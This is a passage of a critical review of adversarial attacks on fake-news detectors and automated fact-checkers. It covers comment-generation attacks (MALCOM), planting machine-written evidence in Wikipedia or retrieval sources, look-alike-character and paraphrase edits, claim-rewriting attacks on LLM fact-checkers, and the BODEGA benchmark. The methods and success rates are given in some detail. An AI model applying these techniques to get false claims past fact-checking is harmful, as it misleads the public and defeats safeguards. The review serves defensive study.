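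Flores and Hao write that Koenders and colleagues, like two other teams, produced "cleverly written fake news articles" that evade detection. This description is generous to Koenders and colleagues, because one of their edited statements begins "TrOmp hsut down American" and they expect readers to recognise many of their results as false. They did not check this with readers or test any defence.

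According to Batool and colleagues, Ali and colleagues (2021) tested four types of neural network on three datasets: LIAR, the Kaggle fake-news data and ISOT. They used four attacks, including TextFooler and DeepWordBug, and varied the size of the detectors and the length of the input. Convolutional networks, which look for short patterns of words, were the most robust, closely followed by recurrent networks, which process words in order. Batool and colleagues quote no success rates and mention no defence. In the TextFooler experiments, the convolutional and recurrent detectors had 15.9% and 16.4% accuracy on fake news after the attack, so the choice between them probably matters little.

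Less information is available about detectors that don't use neural networks. Przybyła and colleagues list two robustness studies of these detectors, by Brown and colleagues (2020) and Smith and colleagues (2021), but don't describe the studies' data, attacks or results.

### MALCOM: changing the verdict from the comment section

Some detectors judge an article partly by the comments below it, since readers tend to react differently to false stories. An attacker can therefore attack these detectors without editing the article. Le, Wang and Lee (2020), in *MALCOM*, trained a program to write comments that make a detector call an article real. This resembles the good-word attacks on spam filters, except that the added text appears under a commenter's name rather than the article author's. Few people expect good grammar in comments, and anyone with an account can post them after the article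 is published.

MALCOM's comment generator writes one word at a time, given the article and some random numbers that make each comment different. Its training minimises the sum of four losses, which count equally:

total loss = language loss + style loss + topic loss + attack loss

The language loss is low if the generator predicts the words of real comments well. The style loss comes from a second network that learns to distinguish real comments from generated ones, while the generator learns to make that harder. The topic loss compares the generated comments with article titles. For an attacker who wants the label "real", the attack loss for one article is:

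attack loss = −log(1 − f)

where f is the detector's probability that the article is fake after the new comment appears. With natural logarithms, the loss is 2.3 if f is 0.9 and 0.1 if f is 0.1. To adjust the generator, the program needs a gradient, which the choice of a single word doesn't provide. During training, it therefore approximates each choice with a weighted mixture of words.

After training, MALCOM generates several comments for an article and selects the one most closely related to its topic. For an article about why Hollywood no longer cast Renée Zellweger, the comment was "why do we need to ruin this season", which doesn't address whether the story is true.

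Without the style and topic losses, the generator was slightly better at fooling detectors, but its comments were worse and less relevant to the article. When trained on the attack loss alone, it repeated the same few words.

### MALCOM's success rates

Le and colleagues used articles from the fact-checking site GossipCop and rumours from PHEME, a collection of Twitter threads about breaking news. In the white-box test, they trained MALCOM directly against a recurrent network. In the black-box test, they used that network as a surrogate and tested MALCOM's comments on five other detectors.

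They also tested a much simpler attack called CopyCat, which copies a real comment from a related article that has the desired label. The success rates were:

| Detector | GossipCop, copied comment | GossipCop, MALCOM | PHEME, copied comment | PHEME, MALCOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (white-box) | 49.7% | 98.1% | 78.4% | 96.6% |
| Another recurrent network | 68.9% | 96.3% | 78.3% | 89.3% |
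| Convolutional network | 68.8% | 94.1% | 76.6% | 89.3% |
| CSI | 67.0% | 91.1% | 82.1% | 88.8% |
| TextCNN | 77.4% | 87.6% | 71.6% | 88.9% |
| dEFEND | 80.2% | 91.2% | 64.4% | 76.0% |

MALCOM's average black-box success rate is close to 90%, but copied comments already reach 64% to 82%. The paper's definition of success may partly explain this. It counts the share of articles labelled "real" among those that the detector "should have otherwise predicted correctly", which seems to include genuinely real articles that need no attack. About 60% of the GossipCop articles are real. The paper also lists an undefined "baseline" with success rates of 42% to 65%, which would fit this reading. MALCOM clearly improves on copied comments, but the table doesn't show how many fake articles it got past a detector.

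The test conditions also favored the attacker. The article was new and had no other comments, so MALCOM's comment was the only one the detector processed. The surrogate and the black-box detectors shared the same training data. The detectors weren't very accurate, scoring 65% to 76% on GossipCop and 61% to 78% on PHEME.

MALCOM had to write more comments when an article already had some. In white-box tests on GossipCop articles with up to 20 existing comments, it kept a success rate of at least 80% if it added four comments for every ten already there. That ratio is easy to reach under an obscure article but would take hundreds of comments under a popular one. The tests didn't include articles with that many comments.

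Le and colleagues trained MALCOM to make real articles look fake as well as to promote fake news. Making real articles look fake worked 92% of the time on GossipCop and 95% on PHEME in the white-box setting. Adding the comment "he's a conservative from a few months ago" made one detector classify a genuine *Guardian* article as fake.

### Filtering the comments

Le and colleagues tested a filter that removes a comment if it contains more than one suspicious spelling or strays too far from the article's topic. The filter cut the success rates of two older attacks, which alter letters or words in a copied comment, by about two thirds. MALCOM kept the highest success rate on both datasets, because its training had favoured correct spelling and relevant comments.

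The filter would also annoy many ordinary users. Its spelling check removed about a third of the real comments that CopyCat had selected, and MALCOM's comments passed the check more often than the real ones did.

A classifier trained to recognise MALCOM's comments was 68% accurate. Le and colleagues estimate that it would remove about 70% of them, along with 30% of human comments. If an article had ten human comments and ten from MALCOM, seven human and three generated comments would remain. At that ratio of generated to human comments, about 40%, MALCOM still succeeded about 80% of the time. This assumes that the attacker neither posts more comments nor retrains the generator to get past the classifier.

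People weren't much better at spotting the comments. In an online test, they correctly identified 61% of generated comments and 58% of human ones. When they saw one of each, they picked the generated one 54% of the time. None of these results was significantly better than guessing, but the first two rest on only 46 and 56 responses, so the test could easily have missed a modest ability to spot the comments.

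Le and colleagues suggest other defences, such as verifying users' identities, keeping training data private and training detectors on malicious comments, but didn't test them.

### Bots that look like people

Verifying accounts would at least make an attacker's work harder. Attackers can also try to evade the classifiers that platforms use to find fake accounts. *Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) looked for the changes that would get a bot past a linear Twitter-bot detector with the least effort, much as Dalvi and colleagues' spammer looked for the easiest disguise. The test covered the 41 accounts that the detector had classified as bots. One version of the attack had to make the detector at least 75% confident that the account was human, to give the attacker some safety margin.

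Kantartopoulos, Pitropakis and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defences for Fake Twitter Account Detection*, attacked a detector based on AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple rules. Przybyła and colleagues cite the study as evidence that such detectors are vulnerable. As a countermeasure, Kantartopoulos and colleagues tried a k-nearest-neighbours classifier, which labels an account by looking at the most similar known accounts.

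Changing only the wording of a bot's tweets may not achieve much if the detector also uses other information about the account. *BotSSCL* (2024) reports that attacks on the text succeeded at most 5% of the time against its detector, which combines several descriptions of each user. That figure comes from the paper's own tests and doesn't cover attackers who also change the bot's behaviour.

### Sharing real news to protect fake news

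Other detectors use data on who shares a post. They represent users and posts as a graph, with a link wherever a user has shared a post. A graph neural network then combines each post's features with those of the users who shared it, and each user's features with those of the posts they shared. If a user has mostly shared fake news, the detector is more likely to classify anything else they share as fake.

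Wang, Dou and colleagues (2023) exploited this in *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement* without changing the post's text. In a direct attack, an account with a respectable history shares the fake post. In an indirect attack, an account that has already shared the fake post then shares real news. Suppose a detector scored each account by averaging its posts, counting fake ones as 1 and real ones as 0. An account that had shared only the fake post would score 1. After sharing five real posts, it would score about 0.17, and the fake post would look more credible too.

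To imitate a coordinated campaign, Wang and colleagues used three groups of real accounts from their data. "Bots" had shared one post each, "cyborgs" (accounts run partly by people and partly by software) more than ten, and "crowd workers" more than twenty, all of them real news. Crowd workers cost more than bots but have more influence. On data from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, the attacker controlled 100 bots that could share one post each, 50 cyborgs that could share three each, and 20 crowd workers that could share five each.

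A reinforcement-learning program learned by trial and error which account should share which post. It gained a point when the classifier mislabelled a target post and lost one otherwise. It was trained on a surrogate model of the same type as the victim and had access to the whole graph, including the posts' correct labels.

The table shows how often indirect attacks succeeded on fake posts, compared with adding random links:

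| Detector | PolitiFact, random | PolitiFact, learned | GossipCop, random | GossipCop, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 45% | 92% | 28% | 64% |
| GAT | 14% | 33% | 6% | 21% |
| GraphSAGE | 13% | 28% | 25% | 36% |

GCN was by far the easiest to fool. It takes a weighted average over a post's neighbours in the graph, so a few unusual accounts can shift the result. GAT learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The coordination wasn't always necessary, since cyborgs alone succeeded 91% of the time against GCN on PolitiFact.

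Wang and colleagues count every target post with the wrong label after the attack, and they don't say whether the detectors had labelled all of them correctly before. GraphSAGE was already wrong on about 20% of PolitiFact posts, so its 28% may include old mistakes. The 33% for GAT is also the rate given for posts the detector had scored between 0.5 and 0.7. For other posts, the rate was 18%.

The attack worked much less often on popular posts. With ten crowd workers on PolitiFact, it succeeded against GCN for 30% of fake posts with fewer than ten shares, but only 6% of those with at least a hundred. An attacker would therefore have to act before a post spreads, which is also when the platform would most like to catch it.

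Wang and colleagues recommend that platforms use several kinds of detector and watch the other activity of accounts that share a suspicious post, including accounts with good records. They tested neither suggestion. *A General Black-box Adversarial Attack on Graph-based Fake News Detectors* (2024) extended the attack to detectors that build their graphs in different ways, again by adding shares from accounts the attacker controls.

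## 2022 to 2026: Planted evidence and small edits against newer fact-checkers

An attacker who can plant a false document in the sources a fact-checker searches can change its verdict without editing the claim. Unlike poisoning a spam filter's training mail, this attack requires no retraining, because the system reads the false document while checking the claim.

FEVER systems search Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. In *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*, Du, Bosselut and Manning (2022) mention two cases of biased editing. Nationalist bias persisted on the Croatian Wikipedia for at least ten years, and employees of a medical device company edited articles to favour treatments that used its product. People wrote those edits, and Du and colleagues wanted to know what would happen if a language model wrote them instead.

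### Adding false articles

They gave each claim as a headline to Grover, the news-writing model, and had it write ten Wikipedia-style articles. This added nearly a million documents to the 5.4 million already in the collection. One false claim was that the wrestling event Starrcade began in 1988, though that year's event was the sixth. Given this claim, Grover described Starrcade as a monthly event held between 1988 and 2003.

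Du and colleagues ran three FEVER systems on claims whose correct label was "refuted" or "not enough information". They also tried a weaker attack, in which at most one planted sentence could reach the verdict stage. Accuracy was as follows:

| System | Refuted: before | Refuted: one sentence | Refuted: full attack | Not enough information: before | Not enough information: one sentence | Not enough information: full attack |
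|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorefBERT | 74.0% | 47.2% | 39.6% | 72.1% | 22.4% | 17.5% |
| KGAT | 72.5% | 48.6% | 42.5% | 69.0% | 19.5% | 15.6% |
| MLA | 78.7% | 73.0% | 71.8% | 73.1% | 48.8% | 31.9% |

Most of CorefBERT's changed answers became "supported", the verdict someone spreading a false claim wants. Random Wikipedia sentences did much less harm than the planted ones, so the harm came from the content of the planted text.

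Accuracy fell most on claims labelled "not enough information". For these claims, the planted article is often the only relevant text, so a system that answers "supported" has arguably interpreted its evidence correctly. The error lies in treating the source as reliable, and nothing in FEVER trains systems to assess sources. For refuted claims, the collection still contains genuine evidence that contradicts the planted text, which seems to have helped MLA. Its accuracy on these claims was 71.8% when the real evidence was also available, but fell to 29.8% when Du and colleagues gave it only Grover's articles.

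In another experiment, they added a sentence to an existing article, either a paraphrase of the claim or a garbled version that shouldn't confuse a person. For a claim about the release date of Damon Albarn's debut album, one garbled sentence was about the debut of "Matt Coldplay" in the year 202. On claims labelled "not enough information", KGAT's accuracy fell from 69.0% to 22.7% with paraphrases and to 16.7% with garbled sentences. The errors on garbled sentences are real reading failures, since a sentence about Matt Coldplay is not evidence about Albarn.

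Du and colleagues tested the full attack under conditions that made it somewhat easier. Grover was given the exact wording of the claim and copied it outright in about 20% of cases, and the researchers assumed that the search would find an article if it named the right people or things. Their comparison with human disinformation is also weak. They added 74 million documents from online news, which lowered accuracy by only about 3 points, and concluded that synthetic disinformation is more effective. But they had selected those documents by keyword, not because they were false, and people have little reason to spread lies about some of the facts being checked, such as the start date of Starrcade.

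Du and colleagues tested no automatic defence, but they asked crowd workers to pick out the machine-written evidence. The workers found only 23.6% of it.

### Hiding evidence and planting it

*Fact-Saboteurs* (Abdelnabi and Fritz, 2022) classifies attacks on evidence by the attacker's goal and what the attacker can alter. "Camouflaging" hides the sentences that would settle a claim, and "planting" supplies sentences that support a false one. Some attackers can replace the original text, while others can only add to it. The classification also covers how much of the original content an edit must preserve, which models the attacker needs, and how much the attacker knows about the target model.

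An attacker can camouflage a sentence by swapping letters for look-alikes from other alphabets or inserting invisible characters. A reader sees no difference, but the program no longer recognises the words. The attacker can also have a language model write several paraphrases and keep the one that ranks lowest in a search for the claim. That paraphrase usually ranks lowest because it leaves out the fact that matters, though everything it does say can be true.

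To plant evidence, their program takes a sentence that contradicts the claim, blanks out its most important words and fills the gaps so that the sentence agrees with the claim. They tested these attacks on KGAT, which had an accuracy of 89.0% on supported claims and 71.2% on refuted ones before any attack:

| Attack | Supported, original replaced | Supported, original kept | Refuted, original replaced | Refuted, original kept |
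|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters | 39.7% | 88.3% | 50.3% | 70.6% |
| Paraphrase that omits the key fact | 51.0% | 88.8% | 54.3% | 71.0% |
| Rewriting to agree with the claim | not tested | not tested | 49.2% | 51.2% |

Camouflaging reduced accuracy most on supported claims, and most of the changed verdicts became "not enough information". Camouflaging failed completely if the original sentence was still available anywhere. Planting worked almost as well even when the original remained, so an attacker who can't alter a newspaper's archive can publish his own page instead. When the program generated several rewrites and kept the most convincing one, accuracy on refuted claims fell further, to 38.4%.

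The attacker doesn't need much inside knowledge. The look-alike attack lowered overall accuracy to 45% when the attacker used the victim's own search model, and to 47% when the attacker used a different, weaker one. Having a tenth of the training data was nearly as useful as having all of it.

Getting true claims labelled "refuted" was much harder. In one test, three planted sentences stated that Columbia Pictures had released the film *Soul Food*, which Fox 2000 Pictures released. KGAT still labelled the true claim "supported", and its confidence fell only from 0.96 to 0.86. Abdelnabi and Fritz suspect that the system looks for any sentence that agrees with the claim and ignores those that don't, which would also explain why it is so easy to get false claims labelled "supported". But KGAT's language model may also have learned during training who released *Soul Food*.

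Abdelnabi and Fritz tested only one defence, which was to reword the claim before checking it in case the planted text worked only against the original wording. It didn't help. Under the look-alike attack, accuracy on refuted claims was 51.6% with the original wording and 46.6% with the new wording. The test left out claims whose verdict changed through rewording alone, so it doesn't measure how much the defence would reduce accuracy on ordinary claims.

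They didn't test their other suggestions, which seem more promising. A system could read the text as an image, which would counter look-alike characters, or require agreement between independent sources. It could also check whether the suspicious sentences contradict one another, as the three about *Soul Food* did by giving its release date as 2004, 2009 and 2012.

Some newer fact-checkers use a language model to split a claim into smaller questions and search for each one, which offers some protection against older attacks. When planted documents made up 8% of the evidence, an attack called PoisonedRAG succeeded 57.4% of the time against a simple system, but only 42.4% against DEFAME and 45.3% against InFact, which both split claims. *Fact2Fiction* (2025) describes an attack that plants an answer to each smaller question. The attack also uses the fact-checker's justifications for its verdicts,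 which show the attacker what evidence to counter. With only 1% of the evidence poisoned, it succeeded 42.4% of the time against DEFAME and 46.0% against InFact.

### Seventeen small edits to the claim

In *FactEval*, Mamta and Cocarascu (2025) returned to editing claims, now to attack language models that answer from a prompt. Their rules make simple changes that supposedly preserve the label. The paper gives the number of edit types as 16 but lists 17, including typing errors, phonetic spellings and look-alike characters. One rule adds "and true is true" three times to the end of the claim. Another rewrites words in "leet", the online style that turns "Scandal" into "5candal".

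They tested BERT, which they had trained on FEVER, and three small language models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. All four received evidence with the claim. The table shows accuracy for some of the edits. Llama and Mistral saw six solved examples in the prompt, while Gemma had none and had to think step by step. (The paper's figures for Gemma without that instruction contradict each other.)

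| Edit | BERT | Llama 3 | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 66.6% | 83.8% | 72.1% |
| Contractions expanded | 81.8% | 63.4% | 81.9% | 66.5% |
| Typing errors | 75.0% | 59.0% | 78.2% | 62.9% |
| "And true is true" | 80.3% | 41.2% | 77.5% | 65.8% |
| Words jumbled | 73.2% | 48.7% | 59.9% | 52.2% |
| Look-alike characters (50%) | 70.9% | 51.2% | 69.7% | 57.1% |
| Leet (50%) | 48.7% | 38.2% | 43.0% | 44.3% |

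Leet harmed every model the most and brought Llama close to the 33% expected from guessing. Liu and colleagues describe typing errors, tautologies and phonetic spellings as especially disruptive, but these figures don't support that, except that the tautology harmed Llama almost as much as leet did. However, a claim with half its letters in leet would also put off many readers. In Mamta and Cocarascu's printed examples of look-alike characters, the models mostly switched to "not enough information", which is little help to someone trying to pass off a false claim as true.

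BERT's 12-point drop in the second row of the table is odd, because few short claims contain a contraction, so expanding contractions should leave most of them unchanged. BERT's score fell almost exactly as much when the rules spelled out numbers or replaced adjectives. Perhaps the edited claims differed from the originals in some other way, such as formatting. If so, about 12 points of each BERT drop have nothing to do with the edit. That would also weaken the paper's conclusion that Mistral and Gemma are more robust than BERT, since measured from the second row, leet lowered BERT's score by 33 points and Mistral's by 39.

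Some edits also changed the facts. Swapping neighbouring characters turned the true claim that *No Way Out* was released in 1997 into a claim about 1979. Llama and Gemma correctly answered "refuted", but the paper counts both answers as errors. The synonym rule turned the film title *A Good Day to Die Hard* into "A nice Day to Die Hard". Jumbling the words can easily swap subject and object, so some of the answers counted as errors in that row are probably correct too.

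Retraining BERT on edited claims worked well against leet. Accuracy on heavily edited claims rose from 48.7% to 77.1%, while accuracy on ordinary claims fell only from 94.0% to 93.0%. Retraining did not help against swapped characters, where accuracy stayed at 72%. Accuracy on ordinary claims varies slightly with the type of edit, which suggests that Mamta and Cocarascu retrained BERT separately for each type. A real service would need one classifier that resists all of them.

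For Mistral, they put six original and six edited examples in the prompt instead. Accuracy rose from 43.0% to 51.1% on heavy leet and from 59.9% to 69.0% on jumbled claims. Accuracy on ordinary claims usually rose too, probably because the prompt contained more examples. But most of the other edits became more effective, and the tautology examples lowered accuracy on ordinary claims from 83.8% to 77.4%.

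### Many attacks, no common test

In September 2025, Liu and colleagues counted 53 attacks on fact-checkers. Of these, 38 edit or invent claims, 13 tamper with evidence, and two create new pairs of claims and evidence. Published defences addressed ten of the claim attacks but only two of the evidence attacks.

One of those two attacks removes details from genuine evidence, so that it no longer settles the claim. Training on similar examples improved classifiers' detection of the missing details by up to 16.8 F1 points. The other attack fills the search results with relevant but neutral articles. Combining keyword and neural search ranked the useful articles higher, but neither this defence nor the training addresses planted false evidence.

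Liu and colleagues complain that the field has no common evaluation that uses the same victim systems, measures and limits on how much an attacker may change. As a result, nobody can rank the attacks above from their published numbers. Du and colleagues planted ten articles per claim, while Abdelnabi and Fritz planted two sentences. Mamta and Cocarascu gave their models the evidence, and *Fact2Fiction* reports success rates instead of accuracy. Cen (2026) has since proposed an evaluation method in *AtomEval*, but only for adversarial claims.

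Even without an attacker, a fact-checker's results on one dataset are a poor guide to its results on another. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models on four datasets. The system that did best on expert-written biomedical claims had an F1 of 0.70 on them but only 0.31 on climate claims from social media. On those climate claims, a classifier given no evidence was right 61.8% of the time, more often than language models and contest-winning systems that had searched for evidence.

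Usmanova and colleagues attribute this partly to poor search results that misled the models and partly to clues in the wording of the claims. Accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points when the models were given the annotators' own evidence instead of the retrieved evidence. An attacker who plants a document is therefore often competing with weak evidence or none at all.

### Fact-checkers that search the live web

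Fact-checkers that search the web don't depend on one fixed collection. *DECEIVE-AFC* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats planting evidence against such systems as unrealistic and attacks only the claim. This somewhat underestimates the danger, since anyone can publish a web page, and a false page has little competition in search results if nobody else has written about the subject.

The attack uses ten tactics, some aimed at the search and others at the language model's reasoning. It can add irrelevant but true background, use double negatives, or replace names with descriptions. For example, the claim that David Bowie only sold records in Jamaica could become the claim that the singer of "Space Oddity" only sold records on the island where Bob Marley was born. The fact-checker then has to identify both the singer and the island before it can look up sales figures.

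GPT-4o writes a version of the claim, and a surrogate fact-checker with web search judges it. Other parts of the program check whether the verdict changed and whether the meaning stayed close to the original, then choose the next tactic. Ou and colleagues tested the finished claims on three other systems, using 1,642 claims, about half of them true. They compared the results with four of the FactEval edits:

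| System | Accuracy before | Most harmful FactEval edit | DECEIVE-AFC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiSS | 77.5% | 69.1% | 61.9% |
| LEMMA | 66.1% | 55.2% | 51.1% |
| DEFAME | 78.7% | 70.6% | 53.7% |

Guessing between two labels is right about 50% of the time, so the attack left LEMMA and DEFAME with almost no useful signal. The attacker did not need to query the three victims while preparing the claims. Leet did nearly as well against LEMMA, but a reader would notice it at once.

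These losses are hard to interpret. Ou and colleagues note that the surrogate often found published fact-checks containing the original claim and its verdict, which helps explain its 90.5% accuracy before the attack. If the other systems found them too, part of the drop in accuracy may have occurred only because searches for the reworded claim no longer found the fact-check. A new false claim has no published fact-check to find, so accuracy on it would probably be lower even before any rewording.

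The check on meaning was also fairly loose. In the final evaluation, a rewritten claim only had to be reasonably similar to the original and not contradict it, and people reviewed the cases that had failed a stricter automatic test. One of the ten tactics adds speculative phrasing, as in "Bowie may only have sold records in Jamaica." This doesn't contradict the original claim, but it is a weaker claim, so a different verdict could be reasonable. The accuracy figures also combine false claims that passed as true with true claims that the systems rejected.

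Ou and colleagues suggest training the language model on pairs of original and rewritten claims, and checking its search queries and sources before it reaches a verdict. They tested neither defense, so it is unknown how much either would lower accuracy on ordinary claims.

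## 2023 to 2024: A shared benchmark for attacks on credibility classifiers

Przybyła and colleagues built a common test for attacks on credibility classifiers because nearly every earlier study had used its own data, classifier and attack. Nobody could tell from the published success rates, for example, whether TextFooler or MALCOM was the stronger attack. In 2025, Liu and colleagues complained that research on attacks against fact-checkers still had no common test.

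The BODEGA software (Benchmark for Adversarial Example Generation in Credibility Assessment) runs different attacks on the same texts and classifiers and scores every attack the same way.

### Four tasks and one attacker

BODEGA uses four existing datasets:

| Task | Input | Training texts | Texts to attack | Non-credible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan news | A whole article | 60,235 | 400 | 50% |
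| Propaganda | One sentence | 12,675 | 416 | 29% |
| Fact-checking | A FEVER claim with its evidence | 172,763 | 405 | 51% |
| Rumours | A Twitter thread | 8,694 | 415 | 33% |

The attack sets are small because some attacks take a long time to run. For the propaganda task, professional annotators had marked 14 techniques in 371 newspaper articles, and a sentence counts as propaganda if it overlaps any marked passage. The fact-checking task leaves out claims labelled "not enough information", so there are two possible answers. The rumour threads cover six news events. The classifiers are trained on five and attacked on the sixth, the 2015 shooting at the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. This resembles real use, since a detector usually has to judge events it hasn't seen before.

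BODEGA's grey-box attacker can edit any part of the input, including the Wikipedia evidence in the fact-checking task and other users' replies in a rumour thread. Przybyła and colleagues defend this by pointing to vandalism and hoax articles on Wikipedia and to replies from anonymous accounts. Even so, an attacker who can change both a claim and its evidence has much more power than one who can only reword a post.

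BODEGA runs each attack both untargeted and targeted. The targeted attacks start only from non-credible texts that the classifier caught, at most 205 for fact-checking and 123 for propaganda. Small differences between targeted results may therefore be due to chance.

### The BODEGA score

Instead of setting a minimum similarity and counting changed labels, Przybyła and colleagues give credit only if the label changes, and then measure how similar the two texts are:

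BODEGA score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity

Confusion is 1 if the classifier's label changed and 0 if it didn't. Semantic similarity comes from BLEURT, a neural network trained to estimate how close two sentences are in meaning. For texts with several sentences, BODEGA matches each sentence with its edited version and averages the results. Character similarity depends on the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single letters that someone would have to add, remove or replace:

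character similarity = 1 − (Levenshtein distance ÷ length of the longer text)

The propaganda sentence in which BERT-ATTACK replaced "Despite" with "Given" shows how this works. The classifier's label changed, so confusion is 1. Turning "Despite" into "Given" takes six changes of a letter. The sentence has 131 characters, which gives a character similarity of 1 − 6/131, or about 0.95. The paper doesn't report the semantic similarity for this sentence. With an invented value of 0.80, the result is:

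1 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76

If the classifier had still assigned propaganda a probability of 51%, the score would have been 0, even though the attack had almost worked. The overall score is the average over all texts, including those where the attack failed. An attack that scored 0.76 on half the texts and failed on the rest would get 0.38.

Character similarity makes little difference when an attack swaps a few words, so the score of a successful edit depends mostly on BLEURT. Przybyła and colleagues chose BLEURT partly because its training covered contradictions, which should help it detect small edits that reverse the meaning, such as an added "not". They also tried two alternatives and found no clear evidence that either was better.

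### Eight attacks compared

Przybyła and colleagues tested eight ready-made attacks. The table shows the average untargeted score of six of them over four classifiers, with the average number of queries per text in brackets:

| Attack | Partisan news | Propaganda | Fact-checking | Rumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | 0.56 (910) | 0.46 (76) | 0.57 (153) | 0.25 (860) |
| Genetic | 0.38 (1,741) | 0.49 (887) | 0.52 (846) | 0.24 (2,605) |
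| PWWS | 0.37 (2,052) | 0.46 (132) | 0.48 (226) | 0.21 (1,107) |
| TextFooler | 0.34 (793) | 0.41 (62) | 0.46 (110) | 0.18 (654) |
| DeepWordBug | 0.25 (391) | 0.20 (27) | 0.26 (54) | 0.13 (236) |
| SCPN | 0.00 (12) | 0.11 (12) | 0.07 (12) | 0.01 (11) |

BERT-ATTACK, which takes its replacement words from a language model, did best on three of the four tasks. The genetic attack keeps a population of edited versions and combines the most promising ones. It did slightly better on propaganda but needed more than ten times as many queries. DeepWordBug, which changes letters, produced the texts most similar to the originals but flipped only 19% to 33% of the labels.

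Success rates alone can be misleading. SCPN, which rewrites whole sentences, changed 82% of the labels on partisan news, more than TextFooler's 77%. But its versions had almost nothing in common with the original articles, with a semantic similarity of 0.09 and a character similarity of 0.02.

Rumours look like the hardest task to attack, though the targeted results are very different. Przybyła and colleagues suggest this is because each reply in a thread gives the classifier another clue, so the attacker has to change more of them. They also warn that BLEURT may not work well on tweets.

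### Larger models as victims

The four classifiers were a BiLSTM (a small recurrent network), BERT, and two versions of Google's Gemma with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. The table gives the score of the best attack on each in both settings:

| Task | Setting | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan news | Untargeted | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Partisan news | Targeted | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
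| Propaganda | Untargeted | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Propaganda | Targeted | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Fact-checking | Untargeted | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Fact-checking | Targeted | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Rumours | Untargeted | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Rumours | Targeted | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Targeted attacks on rumours scored much higher than untargeted ones. BERT-ATTACK made BERT miss 69% of the rumours it had previously caught, and made Gemma 7B miss all of those it had caught. This may be because only about a third of the rumour and propaganda texts in the training data are non-credible. The classifiers therefore probably lean towards "credible", so a small edit is enough to make them accept a text they had caught. Making a harmless text look like a rumour is harder, which lowers the untargeted score. In the fact-checking data, where the labels are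 evenly split, targeted attacks were harder against all four classifiers.

The abstract of the BODEGA paper reports that attacks on Gemma were "up to 27% more successful than those on BERT". This figure comes from one comparison, the targeted attack on fact-checking, where the best score was 0.41 against BERT and 0.52 against Gemma 7B. For partisan news, attacks were more successful against BERT, and by a larger margin, with best scores of 0.57 against BERT and 0.31 against Gemma 7B.

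Most attacks did not score higher against the larger model, though it makes sense to compare the best scores because an attacker would use the strongest attack available. In the untargeted setting, eight attacks and four tasks give 32 comparisons between BERT and Gemma 7B. The attack scored lower against Gemma 7B in 22 and higher in eight. In the targeted setting, the split was 16 to 14. Gemma 7B was much more robust to misspellings. DeepWordBug flipped 53% of BERT's labels on fact-checking but only 6% of Gemma 7B's.

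The results show that a larger model isn't reliably safer. Przybyła and colleagues go further than the results support when they conclude that classifiers built on newer language models are usually more vulnerable than their predecessors, and that a smaller model may be a better choice where people try to evade it. The smallest classifier, the BiLSTM, was the easiest to attack in most of the tests, and both Gemma models are small by current standards.

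### What the successful edits looked like

Przybyła and colleagues read 80 edited texts from BERT-ATTACK's untargeted attack on the BiLSTM, choosing the 20 with the highest scores in each task:

| Effect of the edit | Partisan news | Propaganda | Fact-checking | Rumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 6 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Punctuation or typing error | 0 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Grammatical change | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
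| Small change of meaning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Change only in less important sentences | 13 | – | – | 2 |
| Large change of meaning | 1 | 0 | 5 | 8 |

Only large changes of meaning counted as failures, and by that standard 82.5% of the edits succeeded. Some were as small as replacing "homes" with "houses", which changed a propaganda label, or replacing a comma in the evidence with a question mark, which changed a fact-checking label. But the edits judged were the best-scoring ones against a weak classifier, and a quarter of those for fact-checking and two fifths of those for rumours still failed.

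One of the failures edited the claim that *Hannah and Her Sisters* is a 1986 American film, changing the year to 1987. The evidence still gave 1986, so the edited claim was false and a classifier would have been right to answer "refuted". BODEGA nevertheless ranked this among the 20 best attacks on fact-checking, because only one digit had changed.

Changing a single word matters less in a news article. In a partisan report on the fall of Aleppo, the attack changed "east Aleppo" to "south Aleppo" in one sentence. This introduced a factual error, but the article had hundreds of other words, and its political slant stayed the same.

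### Whether long texts are easier to attack

Przybyła and colleagues list long inputs as a risk factor, but Jin and colleagues had found that a fake-news detector for articles averaging 885 words was more resistant to TextFooler than classifiers of shorter texts.

TextFooler's success rates on news articles were similar in Jin and colleagues' study and in BODEGA, although news looks resistant in the first and vulnerable in the second. It flipped 80% of BERT's correct labels in Jin and colleagues' fake-news test. In BODEGA, 85% of the partisan articles that BERT had caught evaded it after TextFooler altered them. The studies differ mainly in the tasks they compare with news. Jin and colleagues used reviews and news topics, where TextFooler flipped 85% to 93% of BERT's correct labels. In BODEGA's targeted setting, it succeeded on 77% of propaganda sentences, 70% of rumours and 49% of false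 claims.

The detectors' accuracy may explain some of the remaining gap. The fake-news detector was almost perfect before the attack, while BERT had an F1 of only 0.75 on partisan news. A less accurate classifier probably scores more texts close to the threshold, where changing a few words is enough to change the label.

BODEGA's results don't show a clear effect of length either. Articles and rumour threads are both long, but untargeted attacks scored among the highest on articles and the lowest on rumour threads. Fact-checking inputs are short, and attacks on them did as well as attacks on articles.

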